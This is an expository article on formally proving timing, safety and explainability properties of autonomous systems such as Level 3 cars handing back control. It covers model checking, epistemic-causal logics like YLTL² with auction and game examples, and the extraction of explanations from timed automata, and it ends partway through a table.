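# Formal Proof of Self-Explanation, Timing and Safety in Autonomous Systems, and the Disciplines It Requires

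## What it means to prove something about an autonomous system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a particular property. It has had its greatest successes with computer hardware and conventional software. Researchers now also apply it to autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that sense their surroundings and choose their actions without step-by-step human control, such as self-driving cars, drones and inspection robots. A proof might establish that, within a mathematical model, a car always keeps a safe distance, or that its controller always reacts before a deadline.

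Self-explainability is a system's ability to explain its own behaviour without an outside explainer. Research on it is at a much earlier stage. Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026), in *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, reviewed 105 studies and found that most approaches remain conceptual and that there is no standard way to evaluate them. Engineers can prove that a system keeps its distance. Whether they can also prove that it explains itself depends on what a proof consists of and what counts as an explanation.

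### A car that hands back control

A car is driving itself on a motorway while the driver reads. Its sensors detect roadworks ahead that it cannot handle. It must hand back control and tell the driver why, early enough for the driver to act.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains approval rules for cars of this kind, which may drive themselves at up to 130 km/h on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation first took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, by the United Nations' count. Roadworks not known about in advance are an "unplanned event", and the car must issue a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over, as soon as it detects them. It keeps driving in the meantime, and must escalate the demand within 4 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car brings itself to a standstill, but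 it may not begin to stop until at least 10 seconds after the demand started, unless there is a severe failure. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds.

The market for such cars is unsettled. Engineers class them as Level 3, meaning the car drives itself under set conditions and a human must take over on request. Mercedes and BMW are abandoning Level 3 for now, according to a November 2026 article in the German trade press (Autohaus, *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*). But Volkswagen has begun Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*), and General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

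### Functional and extra-functional properties

Engineers usually sort what they want from a system into two groups. Functional properties concern what the system does: the car stays in its lane, detects roadworks and issues a demand. Extra-functional properties, also called non-functional, concern how well or in what manner it does these things. For the car at the roadworks, four of them matter most:

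- Timing: the demand comes early enough for the driver to take over.
- Safety: the handover does not endanger the people in the car or anyone else on the road.
- Privacy: data about the driver do not reach people who should not have them. The car has to check that the driver is available, for example by tracking blinks and head movements, so it holds a good deal of such data.
- Explainability: the driver can find out why the car wants to hand over.

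These properties can conflict. A car also issues a transition demand if the driver seems to have fallen asleep. Explaining that demand fully on a screen every passenger can read harms the driver's privacy.

In practice, the labels "functional" and "non-functional" overlap. "The car shows a reason before it hands over" looks functional because it describes something the car does, but its purpose is explainability, which Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) classify as non-functional in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of verification and robotics researchers, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) list transparency as a quality and explainability as a capability, but elsewhere describe explanations for particular stakeholders as an extra-functional concern. For a proof, the label matters less than whether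 anyone can state the property precisely. Farrell and colleagues warn that many non-functional requirements are difficult to verify formally, and advise engineers to word them from the start in a way that they can later translate into models.

### Model, specification and argument

Every proof about a system has three parts. The formal model is a mathematical description of the system, and usually of its surroundings. The specification is a precise statement of the property the system must have. The argument shows that the model satisfies the specification.

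Writing the specification is often harder than it sounds. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022), in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, point out that every technique for demonstrating trustworthiness, including ordinary testing, needs a specification. Their example is the UK Highway Code's rule on overtaking, which tells drivers to return to the left at the first opportunity, but without cutting in. A human driver knows roughly what this means, but a computer needs a distance, a speed and a definition of cutting in. Whoever supplies these must make choices that the rule leaves open.

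The small example below shows how the three parts fit together. It is a five-state model of a controller for the car at the roadworks. The last column lists every state that can come next.

| State | What is happening | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | The car steers; no demand is active | Driving, Alert |
| Alert | A chime asks the driver to take over; the display is blank | Reason, Manual |
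| Reason | The chime continues; the display reads "Roadworks ahead" | Reason, Manual, Stopped |
| Manual | The driver steers | Manual, Driving |
| Stopped | The car has brought itself to a standstill | Stopped |

The specification is that whenever the car has handed back control, it has shown a reason. Engineers write such statements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. The formula is G(Manual → O Reason), where G means "always" and O means "now or at some earlier step".

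Writing the sentence in symbols exposes a mistake in it. A car that explained only the first handover of a journey would satisfy the formula, because it did show a reason at some earlier step. The specification should therefore require that the car has shown a reason since it last took over the driving.

Model checking is an automatic search through all behaviours of a model for a violation of the specification. For this controller, the program tracks the current state and whether the display has shown a reason since the car last took over. It begins in Driving, with no reason shown, and one step later it can reach Alert, still with no reason shown. Alert can lead to Reason, which the specification allows, or to Manual with no reason shown, which violates it. When the program finds this violation, it stops and prints the trace, a step-by-step record of the failing run: Driving, Alert, Manual.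 This happens when a quick driver hears the chime and grabs the wheel before the text appears. A test driver who always waits for the text would never discover the problem.

Some ways of repairing the controller are worse than the fault. The car could ignore the steering wheel until the text is on the display. This satisfies the specification, but under the United Nations rules the driver must be able to override the system at any time. The car could also hold back the chime until the text is ready, but then it would no longer issue the demand as soon as it detects the roadworks. A better repair is to delete Alert and go straight from Driving to Reason, so that the chime and the text start together. When the model checker runs again, it finds only four reachable situations: Driving with no reason shown, and Reason, Manual and Stopped, each with a reason shown. None violates the specification.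 The car could pass through these situations in endlessly many orders, but checking all four is enough to prove that this model satisfies the specification.

This proves very little, however, because a controller that never leaves Driving, and so never hands back control, would pass the same check. Verification researchers distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. A safety property in this sense need not concern physical harm. The specification above is a safety property. To rule out a controller that never hands back control, engineers also need a liveness property, for example that detecting roadworks always leads to a demand.

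### From the model to the machine

Real controllers have far more than five states. Each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of situations to search, so thirty of them can produce over a billion, and a quantity such as speed has infinitely many possible values. In theorem proving, the engineer instead writes down assumptions and derives the property from them by rules of logic, while a computer checks each step. If the car keeps a constant speed v for T seconds after the demand and then brakes at a constant rate a, it stops after a distance of vT + v²/2a, so it stops short of the roadworks whenever it detects them from further away than that. The proof covers every speed, waiting time and braking rate, which no search through individual cases could do. At 130 km/h, with a 10-second wait and braking at 4 metres per second squared, normally the most that the regulation allows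 in this manoeuvre, the distance is about 520 metres. If the sensors have a shorter range than that, the car has to slow down while it waits, and the theorem no longer applies because it assumes a constant speed during the wait.

Both kinds of argument are about the model, which can differ from the physical car. In the repaired controller, the chime and the text start in the same step, but a physical car has no such steps. If its display takes half a second longer than its loudspeaker, the quick driver can again take over without seeing a reason. The proof is still correct, but its model leaves out this delay. Likewise, the formula for the stopping distance assumes a constant braking rate, which a car on ice may not achieve.

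For this reason many specifications take what Farrell and colleagues call the assumption/guarantee style, in which the system guarantees certain properties if certain assumptions hold. Someone then has to check whether those assumptions hold on the road. Assumptions about other people are especially fragile. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that a specification for urban driving has to assume limits on what other drivers might do, and that the safety of the whole system is in doubt once a driver goes beyond them. Hardware trials exist largely to measure the difference between a model or simulation and the physical system, which engineers often call the reality gap.

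### What counts as an explanation

The toy controller "explains" itself by displaying two words. Whether those words are an explanation depends on the definition, and several current definitions build on the one by Köhl and colleagues. On their account, information is an explanation if processing it, in a given context, makes any representative member of a target group understand some aspect of the thing to be explained, which philosophers call the explanandum. Here the explanandum is the transition demand, the aspect is the reason for it, and the recipient is the driver, who belongs to the target group of ordinary motorists.

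Under this definition, what counts as an explanation depends on the audience. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, illustrate this with a navigation system that directs a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident. An engineer could find the reason in the message log. The log would explain nothing to an average driver, but an accident symbol on the map might. A spoken message would not work for a deaf driver. Limited time to take in an explanation, or a security policy that forbids the system to reveal certain information, can narrow the options further.

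Bohlender and Köhl call a system explainable if someone or something can produce such explanations of it, even a human expert or the writer of a manual. They call it self-explainable if the system itself produces them.

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four earlier definitions, including that of Köhl and colleagues, and combined them into one. The combined definition requires less of a single explanation, which need only contribute to understanding, because people often come to understand something over several exchanges. It also adds a goal, such as trust, and separates the system that explains from the system being explained. Self-explainability is the special case in which the two are the same. If the driver learns the reason for the handover only from the manufacturer's phone app that evening, the car was explainable but, on this definition,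 not self-explainable. Beyer and colleagues are more lenient and accept an external component as part of an extended system. Leue and colleagues also define timing by whether an explanation comes before, during or after what it explains. An explanation that comes after the handover may help an accident investigator, but it is too late for the driver.

The word "understand" makes these definitions hard to use in a proof. The toy model has a state in which text is on the display, but none in which the driver understands the text. An engineer could add one and stipulate that the driver reaches it after looking at the display for two seconds. The model checker would then confirm that every driver who looks for two seconds understands, but only because the engineer had assumed it. Finding out whether two seconds are enough takes experiments with people.

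Even experiments need careful design. Bohlender and Köhl require that a person actually understand, not just feel that they do, and they doubt that the person's later actions always show the difference. An engineer who receives the finished fix for a bug can repair the program without understanding what was wrong. Similarly, a driver who takes the wheel within three seconds may have reacted to the chime without knowing that there are roadworks ahead.

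One response is to define explanation without mentioning understanding. Beyer and colleagues require an explanation of behaviour to contain the important features that led to it, at least one reason, and the steps that shaped it. They call a system self-explainable if it can generate and output such explanations while running. A program could plausibly check a message for these parts. But a message can contain all of them and still confuse the driver, so a proof of self-explainability in this sense would leave out much of what people want from explanations. In the more ambitious *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber write explainability in a logic that can express what an agent knows about the causes of an observation.

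In their final definition, Leue and colleagues describe an explanation as "provably correct" information that "measurably contributes" to a representative recipient's understanding. Correctness is established by proof, while goodness, their term for correctness together with a measurable benefit, also requires evidence from people. This seems the more promising approach, because it does not rely on proof to answer a question that needs an experiment. Proving correctness is still difficult because, as Leue and colleagues acknowledge, models of a system's surroundings are idealisations, whose complete correctness is a problem.

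For the car at the roadworks, the evidence must show whether the explanation is true of the system, whether it arrives in time for the driver to act on it, and whether it serves a person who was reading a moment ago and now has to steer. If the car had instead issued the demand because the driver had unfastened the seat belt, "Roadworks ahead" would be a false explanation even with roadworks in plain view.

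## Logical definitions of explainability and how a computer checks them

A driver can work out why a car hands back control only if the reason affects something the driver can observe. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, turn this idea into a definition, under which a system is explainable to an agent if, whenever a given outcome occurs, the agent's observations are enough to know its cause. An agent is any person or program taking part in the system. Suppose a car sounds the same chime whether it hands back control because of roadworks or because of an unfastened seat belt, and displays nothing. Its handovers are then not explainable to the driver, because the chime fits both causes.

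This definition treats explainability as a flow of information from the system to the agent. It avoids the word "understand" because a model checker cannot test understanding. To prove that useful information reaches the agent, Finkbeiner and colleagues adapt existing logics for proving that secret information does not reach an outsider.

### A losing bidder

The paper's main example is a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls step by step, and the first bidder wins. In the model, the auction can stay open after the first bid, so the losers cannot infer from its closing when that bid came. In the blind version, bidders cannot see one another's bids. The table shows a three-bidder run from the paper next to another possible run that looks the same to Bidder 1.

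| Step | Auction | Actual run | Alternative run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | No bids | No bids |
| 2 | Open | Bidder 2 bids | No bids |
| 3 | Open | Bidders 2 and 3 bid | Bidders 2 and 3 bid |
| 4 | Open | Bidder 1 bids | Bidder 1 bids |
| 5 | Closed | Bidder 2 wins | Bidder 2 wins the tie |

In the actual run, Bidder 1 lost because they had not bid by step 2. A bid at step 2 would have tied with Bidder 2's, and Bidder 1 might have won because the model does not specify who wins a tie. In the alternative run, a bid at step 3 would have been early enough. In both runs, Bidder 1 sees an open auction for four steps, bids in the fourth and loses. Bidder 1 can conclude that they should have bid earlier, but not how much earlier, so they do not know the cause.

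### Building the formula

Whenever Bidder 1 loses, Bidder 1 must know why. Finkbeiner and colleagues express this requirement in YLTL² (the Y stands for "why"), a logic that adds knowledge and causes to ordinary temporal logic.

The outermost operator, G, means "always", so G(loss → ...) requires whatever follows the arrow to be true at every step where Bidder 1 has just lost.

The definition also uses "is the cause of", written X ⇝ loss, where X is a property of runs. To find the cause, one varies Bidder 1's bids in the actual run and leaves everyone else's unchanged. A variation belongs to X if Bidder 1 is certain to lose both in it and in every variation that makes only some of the same changes. Bidder 1 would still have lost after adding a bid at step 3 or dropping the one at step 4, so these variations belong to X, but a variation with a bid at step 2 does not. X is therefore the property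 "Bidder 1 does not bid by step 2". This notion of cause comes from earlier work on single runs, including *Synthesis of Temporal Causality* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues, 2024), which gives an algorithm for computing such causes, for example the cause of an error that a model checker has found.

Bidder 1 knows p, written K₁(p), if p holds in every run of the system that matches everything Bidder 1 has observed so far. Bidder 1 cannot rule out any of these runs, so if p fails in even one, Bidder 1 does not know p.

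Finally, ∃X means "there is a property X such that". Slightly simplified, the whole formula is:

G(loss → ∃X K₁(X ⇝ loss))

The order of the last two operators matters. K₁(∃X ...) would require only that Bidder 1 know the loss had some cause, and the blind auction would satisfy that. With ∃X in front, the same X must be the cause in every run that Bidder 1 cannot rule out. In the blind auction, the cause is "no bid by step 2" in one such run and "no bid by step 3" in another, so no single X is the cause in all of them.

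Finkbeiner and colleagues call this requirement internal causal explainability, because X concerns only the agent's own actions. External causal explainability uses the same formula, but X concerns everyone else's actions. In the actual run, the external cause is that Bidder 2 bid at step 2 or step 3, or that Bidder 3 bid at step 3. Since Bidder 1 bid only at step 4, Bidder 1 could have won only if none of those three bids had been made. In full causal explainability, X can concern all actions together.

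Full explainability implies both of the others. The internal cause is the part of the full cause that remains when everyone else's actions stay as they actually were and only the agent's own vary. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove that if the full cause is the same in every run the agent cannot rule out, so is this part. The same argument applies to the external cause, with the agent's own actions held fixed instead.

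### One extra signal, and what it gives away

The obvious fix is to publish all the bids. Bidder 1 can then rule out the alternative run, because Bidder 2's bid at step 2 was visible. Only how the auction settles ties remains hidden. If Bidder 1 tied for the first bid, they know that they lost by chance.

But bidders may have good reasons to keep their bids private. The same logic can express this privacy requirement as G(¬K₁(b₂)), which means that Bidder 1 never knows that Bidder 2 is bidding. The blind auction satisfies the requirement and the public auction violates it.

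The explained version adds one signal to the blind auction. When the first bid comes in, the auction tells all bidders that someone has bid, without saying who. The signal comes at step 2 in the actual run and at step 3 in the alternative run, so Bidder 1 can now tell the two runs apart. In every run with a signal at step 2, the internal cause of the loss is that Bidder 1 had not bid by then, so Bidder 1 knows the cause.

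The signal does not provide external explainability. Bidder 1 still cannot tell whether Bidder 2 or Bidder 3 made the first bid, or who bid after that.

To check these verdicts automatically, Finkbeiner and colleagues built a prototype and ran it on each version with two to five bidders:

| Version | Internal | External | Full | Bidder 2's bids private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | No | No | Yes |
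| Public | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explained | Yes | No | No | Only with three or more bidders |

The explainability checks took about a second or less with two bidders and 7 to 10 seconds with five. Each added bidder roughly doubled the time, in line with the growth of the model. No privacy check took longer than 1.3 seconds.

With only two bidders, explainability and privacy conflict, because if the signal comes and Bidder 1 has not bid, the bid must be Bidder 2's. With a third bidder, Bidder 1 cannot tell which of the other two bid. The external requirement still fails with two bidders. Although Bidder 1 then knows who bid first, the external cause can include Bidder 2's later bids, which the signal does not reveal.

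Finkbeiner and colleagues describe the trade-off between explainability and privacy as inherent, but its severity depends on the exact requirements, and the privacy formula here is limited in two ways. First, it forbids Bidder 1 from knowing that Bidder 2 is bidding but allows Bidder 1 to know that Bidder 2 is not bidding, which Bidder 1 can infer as long as there has been no signal. Second, it covers only the present step. An auction that waited until it closed to announce when the first bid had come would satisfy the formula even with two bidders, although Bidder 1 would then learn about Bidder 2's bid a few steps late.

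### Two more games

Rock Paper Scissors illustrates the difference between internal and external explainability. In the version that Finkbeiner and colleagues model, players learn only whether they lost or drew, not what the other player chose. The game is still fully explainable, because a player who loses with rock can infer that the other player chose paper and that scissors would have won.

A popular variant adds a fourth move, the well, which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. A player who loses with rock may then have faced either paper or the well. Scissors would have beaten paper, and paper would have beaten the well, so the player does not know what they should have done, and internal explainability fails. External explainability still holds, because the player knows which of the opponent's moves rock would have beaten. In the explained auction, internal explainability held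 and external explainability failed, so neither requirement implies the other. The fourth move also gives the opponent a little privacy, since a loss with rock no longer proves that they chose paper. Each check took about a second or less.

The largest tests used a cooperative coin game. Each player chooses heads or tails, and everyone wins if all the coins match. Players see only their own coin and the result. With two players, the game satisfies all three explainability requirements. With three, a player who chose heads and lost cannot tell whether switching to tails would have won, because the other two may have both chosen tails or may have chosen differently from each other.

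Adding the signal "yours was the only coin that did not match" restores internal explainability for any number of players. A player who receives it knows that switching would have won, and a player who loses without receiving it knows that switching would not have helped. But a player who receives it also learns what everyone else chose. Finkbeiner and colleagues ran this game with up to 12 players, where the model has 4,096 transitions between states. The time for the explainability checks grew polynomially with the number of transitions, meaning no faster than some fixed power of that number.

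### Why one run is not enough

For many requirements, a model checker can find a single run that breaks them. Suppose a car must show a reason before it hands over control. The run Driving, Alert, Manual breaks this rule because the car reaches Manual without showing a reason, regardless of what happens in other runs.

Explainability is different because whether Bidder 1 knows the cause of a loss depends on which other runs are possible. If Bidder 2 always bid at step 2, the alternative run could not happen, and Bidder 1 would know the cause after the same sequence of events. "Is the cause of" also refers to other runs, since it depends on what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

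Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty. An ordinary trace property is the set of traces that satisfy it. *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues, 2022) defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies it if the set of all the system's traces is one of those sets. In the paper's security example, any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs are. Showing a violation takes two runs, and a model checker for hyperproperties returns both.

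### How a computer checks the formula

Finkbeiner and colleagues translate the model and the formula into quantified propositional temporal logic, which extends ordinary temporal logic with "for all" and "there is" for yes-or-no variables. A decision procedure for this logic has existed since the 1980s.

For each run that the formula refers to, the translation creates a separate copy of the system's variables and requires that copy to behave as the system does. "Bidder 1 knows p" becomes "p holds for every copy that agrees with this one on everything Bidder 1 has observed so far".

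The difficult part is ∃X, because X is a set of traces and there are infinitely many such sets. If a logic allows unrestricted statements about sets of traces, model checking is generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. YLTL² allows X to appear only in statements of the form "X is the cause of ...". At each moment of each run, at most one set qualifies as the cause, so the program only has to check that the causes in all the relevant runs are the same set, without searching for X. Two sets are the same if every trace belongs to both or to neither. The program can therefore check whether each trace belongs to all of the causes or to none. This replaces a statement about sets of traces with one about single traces, which the older logic can express.

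The method works for a fragment of YLTL². In this fragment, a formula within the scope of ∃X may use "and", "always", "next", their past counterparts and "knows", but not "or". The effect to be explained must be a formula of ordinary temporal logic. All the requirements above meet these conditions.

An earlier version of the paper wrongly claimed that the method was sound for the whole logic. In a correction, Finkbeiner and colleagues give a formula containing "or" for which a system passes the check without satisfying the requirement. The "or" lets different traces use different candidates for X, although the same X should work for all of them.

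### What checking costs

In the worst case, the memory needed is a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height depends on how deeply the formula nests its operators for knowledge and causes. A tower of four twos equals 65,536, and a tower of five is a number with 19,729 digits. The requirements in the experiments nest these operators very little, which helps explain why the checks took seconds.

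The size of the system is a separate problem. The method scales polynomially with the number of transitions, but in the coin game each added player doubles that number. The experiments show that the method works on small models, though a realistic model of a car would first need major simplification.

Finding a cause can take a lot of computation even for a single run. In *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) prove that the exponential growth of the existing algorithm for computing causes is unavoidable, though better programming can still reduce the amount of computation.

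### Counterfactuals and the hiring example

The logic with ∃X grew out of a simpler one, YLTL, which Finkbeiner and Siber published in the journal *Acta Informatica* in October 2025. YLTL uses counterfactuals, statements about what would or might have happened if something had been different, rather than a ready-made notion of cause. The philosopher David Lewis proposed, roughly, that "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds if B is true in all the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. Finkbeiner and Siber replace worlds with runs of the system. Their explainability requirements use the weaker "might", for which B has to be true in at least one of the most similar runs.

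Their example is a simplified hiring process. In each round, an applicant applies with a profession (accounting, sales or IT) and a gender, and a recruiter independently chooses a preferred profession and gender. The applicant gets an offer if both match. The applicant sees the recruiter's preferences after the decision in the explainable version, but never sees them in the unexplainable one. This changes only what the applicant knows, not their power to obtain an offer, because the preferences become visible too late to act on in that round.

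Suppose a woman applies for an IT job, but the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. In the explainable version, she knows she might have received an offer if she had applied for sales. In the unexplainable version, the recruiter might equally have wanted a woman for accounting, so she knows only that she should have done something differently.

Finkbeiner and Siber's formula for internal counterfactual explainability requires that whenever there is no offer, there is a particular pair of attributes of which the applicant knows that it might have led to one. They also define several variants:

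- **Weak** explainability requires only that the applicant know that some pair would have worked, without knowing which. The unexplainable version satisfies this.
- **General** explainability also admits explanations in terms of the recruiter's preferences. This is useful if, say, the applicant has no way of qualifying as an accountant.
- **External** explainability, in this paper, requires that the recruiter know which of the applicant's attributes would have changed the result. It is not the same as external causal explainability, which concerns what an agent knows about other agents' actions.

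The engineer also has to state which runs count as similar, and the answer can differ for each agent. It may make little sense to tell an applicant that she would have had an offer as a man, since she cannot act on this. Finkbeiner and Siber can exclude such runs from her comparisons while keeping them in the recruiter's. The explainable system then fails the internal requirement, because nothing the applicant could have changed would have helped her in rounds in which the recruiter wanted a man. It still satisfies the external requirement. The drawback, which the formula does not show, is that gender decided the outcome in the excluded runs, and an applicant who suspects discrimination would want to know about them.

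There may also be no "most similar run". Suppose a lamp is always on, and ask what would have happened if at some point it had gone off for good. A run in which it goes off after ten steps is closer to the actual run than one in which it goes off after nine, one with eleven steps is closer still, and so on without end. Lewis's full definition covers this case. A "would" statement is true if, from some point in the sequence onwards, B is true in every closer run in which A is true.

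In YLTL, the engineer has to list the candidate explanations in the formula, here the pairs of attributes. YLTL² leaves X open, so the engineer need not think of every possible explanation in advance. But the checking method covers only a fragment of YLTL², whereas Finkbeiner and Siber show that model checking is decidable for every formula of YLTL if the system has finitely many states. They translate YLTL into a first-order logic that can compare the same step in different runs. The worst case is again a tower of exponentials, which is no worse than for a logic with only time and knowledge.

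### Which cause the agent has to know

An agent knows "the cause" only under a particular definition, and researchers disagree about which definition is right. In *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) recall a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Most people would say that Suzy's throw was the cause. But Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown, so simply testing whether the bottle would have broken without her throw fails to identify it as the cause. Coenen and colleagues explain that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solve this by letting the test keep some facts as they actually were, such as Billy's rock not hitting the bottle.

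The auction has a similar structure. Bidder 2's bid at step 2 decided the result, and the two bids at step 3 came too late to matter. Yet the external cause in YLTL² includes all three, because any one of them alone would have beaten Bidder 1. Someone who asks "why did I lose?" probably expects to hear only about the bid at step 2. The definition is better suited to asking what would have had to change for Bidder 1 to win.

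Frenkel and Rutman Moshe offer two alternatives for explaining a single run. A sufficient reason is a set of events that guarantees the outcome whatever else happens. A contrastive explanation is a run as close as possible to the actual one in which the outcome does not occur. Their example is a device that shares a resource between two users and grants every request from User 1. If User 1 makes a request at every step, any one request is a sufficient reason for User 1 eventually getting access. A contrastive explanation has to remove all the requests, since a single remaining one would still lead to access. Checking either kind of explanation is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

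Frenkel and Rutman Moshe let the user choose the definition that suits the explanation they want. Finkbeiner and colleagues likewise suggest that their approach could work with other kinds of explanation, such as showing the agent an alternative run, if one adapts the translation. That flexibility seems sensible, but a proof of explainability means little until one knows which definition of cause it used.

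### What "knows" assumes

The agent in these logics is an ideal reasoner. It remembers everything it has observed and how many steps have passed. It knows the complete model of the system and can compare all of the system's runs, even if there are infinitely many. It also notices everything the model lists as observable, so a driver counts as observing the text on the display even if a book blocks their view. Experiments are needed to determine how far real people fall short of this.

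Under this idealisation, a system can count as explainable without giving any explanation, as ordinary Rock Paper Scissors does. If a car handed back control only for roadworks, the chime alone would make its handovers explainable, because an ideal driver would know the model and infer the reason, even though an ordinary driver might not know what the chime was for.

The wording of a message does not affect whether a system counts as explainable under the logical definition. A car might display "Seat belt" when there are roadworks ahead and "Roadworks ahead" when the driver has unfastened the belt. An ideal driver knows that the labels are swapped and can decode them, so this car is as explainable as one with the right labels. Any other driver would be misled. The logic can establish that a signal distinguishes the causes, but someone else has to establish that people understand it as intended.

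Randomness causes another difficulty. In a pure lottery, nothing the players do affects who wins, so the internal cause of a loss is empty in every run. The players know this, so the lottery satisfies internal causal explainability. That is reasonable for a lottery, but less so for a car if the engineer has left part of its decision-making out of the model and treated it as chance. Finkbeiner and colleagues suggest representing chance as an additional agent who tosses coins. If the requirement covers that agent's actions too, the system has to reveal enough about how the coins fell to explain the outcome.

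Finkbeiner and colleagues say they formalise explainability as a property of a system, in a qualitative, information-theoretic sense, and do not generate explanations. They regard building a self-explaining system from an explainable model as an interdisciplinary problem outside their paper's scope. Finkbeiner and Siber do not address how to present an explanation or which explanations are relevant to a human user, and they say that no definition of explainability is universally correct.

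The checks are most informative when a system fails them. If an ideal reasoner with perfect memory cannot tell from the available signals why the car is handing over control, neither can a tired driver who receives the same signals and forgets half of them. Unless the driver can learn the reason in a way the model omits, such as by looking out of the window, training and better wording will not help, and the engineer has to add a signal. A model checker can detect the missing signal before anyone builds the car. Passing is much less informative, since it shows only that the information is there for someone able to use it.

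The asymmetry is reversed for privacy. A proof of privacy carries over to people, because if an ideal reasoner cannot work out from the signals that Bidder 2 has bid, neither can a real competitor who sees only those signals. A failed privacy check may exaggerate the danger, because it may depend on an inference that no real bidder would make.

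## Explanations derived from system models and from neural networks

Even if a car's signals would let an ideal driver work out why it is handing over control, an ordinary driver needs the reason in words. Engineers could write every message by hand, but they would make mistakes and could not foresee every situation. Schwammberger (2024), in *From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness*, proposes that programs should instead derive explanations from the models that engineers already build when they design and verify a system. She defines the two standards that Leue and colleagues later built into their own definition:

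- An explanation is correct if one can deduce it, for a given explanandum, from provably correct models of the system and its environment. At this stage it is still in a machine-readable form, such as a logical formula.
- An explanation is good if it stems from a correct one and measurably helps a group of recipients to understand the explanandum.

The paper's subtitle, "Only Provably Correct Explanations can Save the World", states her thesis. She argues that natural language is ambiguous, whereas a formula has one meaning, so engineers can apply existing proof techniques to it. She adds that courts and regulators need verifiable explanations to assign liability or admit a system to the market. This is a vision for research, and she does not test it.

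The thesis seems too strong. A mechanic who finds a loose cable can correctly explain a breakdown without proving anything, and courts routinely accept such evidence. The case for proof is better when a car generates thousands of explanations that nobody checks individually, because people then have to rely on the method that produces them.

### Deducing a reason and finding a cause

A deduction from a correct model can be valid without identifying the cause. Suppose a model contains the rule that a chime sounds if and only if the car is demanding a handover. A program can validly deduce the demand from the chime, but "the car is demanding a handover because the chime is sounding" reverses cause and effect. Philosophers illustrate this problem with a flagpole. One can calculate its height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height.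 A valid deduction can also include irrelevant facts. If roadworks always lead to a demand, then "there are roadworks and the radio is on" also implies a demand.

Schwammberger's definition does not specify how the explanation must relate to the explanandum, so it does not exclude these cases. Her method partly compensates by using models that link actions to their causes. A safer definition would include a causal condition, for example that the explanandum would not have occurred in the model without the events named, and that the explanation names no more events than necessary. The chime fails this test because silencing it would not cancel the demand, and the radio also fails. With such a condition, the model has to represent the effects of interventions in the system, and the engineer has to choose among competing definitions of cause.

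The demand for "provably correct" models is hardest to meet for the environment, because Schwammberger includes models of human behaviour in it, and no proof can establish that motorists behave as those models predict.

### Helpful messages that are false

Goodness is also hard to judge, because a useful simplification may be strictly false. Suppose a car demands a handover and displays "Roadworks ahead" whenever its camera detects at least five traffic cones within 300 metres. If the workers have finished but left the cones behind, the message is false, but the driver still looks up, sees the cones and steers around them. The formal explanation, "at least five cones within 300 metres", would have been true but would have taken longer to understand.

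Whether the message counts as good depends on what "stems from" means, which Schwammberger leaves open. If the message must follow logically from the formal explanation, "Roadworks ahead" and many other short messages fail. If a looser connection is enough, a false message can count as good. Engineers could resolve this by listing the questions that each recipient must be able to answer correctly after reading a message. A driver needs to know where to look and how soon to steer, while an investigator who wants to know what the camera detected needs the original formula.

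### Extracting explanations from a timed automaton

*From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (Schwammberger and Klös, 2022) describes how to turn a design model into an explanation model, which connects each action of the system with its possible reasons. The method starts from a timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, which engineers use to prove that a system meets its deadlines. Each transition between states can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the system may take the transition, and an action that the system then performs.

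Their example is a controller for a self-driving car that wants to turn at a junction. The cars settle who goes first by broadcasting priority numbers, which start at zero and rise the longer a car waits. The controller has four states:

1. Far away: there is no junction in range.
2. Crossing ahead: the car broadcasts its priority and waits for a fixed time. If its path conflicts with another car's, or another car has an equal or higher priority, it returns to the first state.
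3. Manoeuvre pending: the path is free and the car has the highest priority. It aborts only if a car with a much higher priority arrives, such as an emergency vehicle.
4. On crossing: the car makes its turn.

To extract the explanation model, a program would take each action and search backwards through the automaton for the conditions that allow it. These conditions become the branches of a tree with the action at its root. Engineers then refine the tree in several steps, each of which produces a usable model:

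| Model | What changes | In the junction example |
|---|---|---|
| EM1 | The program links all actions to their possible reasons | The tree includes internal bookkeeping, such as counting aborted turns |
| EM2 | It hides branches that do not matter for the purpose of the explanation | The counters disappear |
| EM3 | It hides branches that do not matter to this type of recipient | For a passenger, only starting and aborting the turn remain |
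| EM4 | An expert adds knowledge that the automaton lacks | Plain-language text replaces clock values and priority numbers |
| EM5 | The car uses the model and adapts it to one person and to software updates | A passenger can ask for more detail or switch an explanation off |

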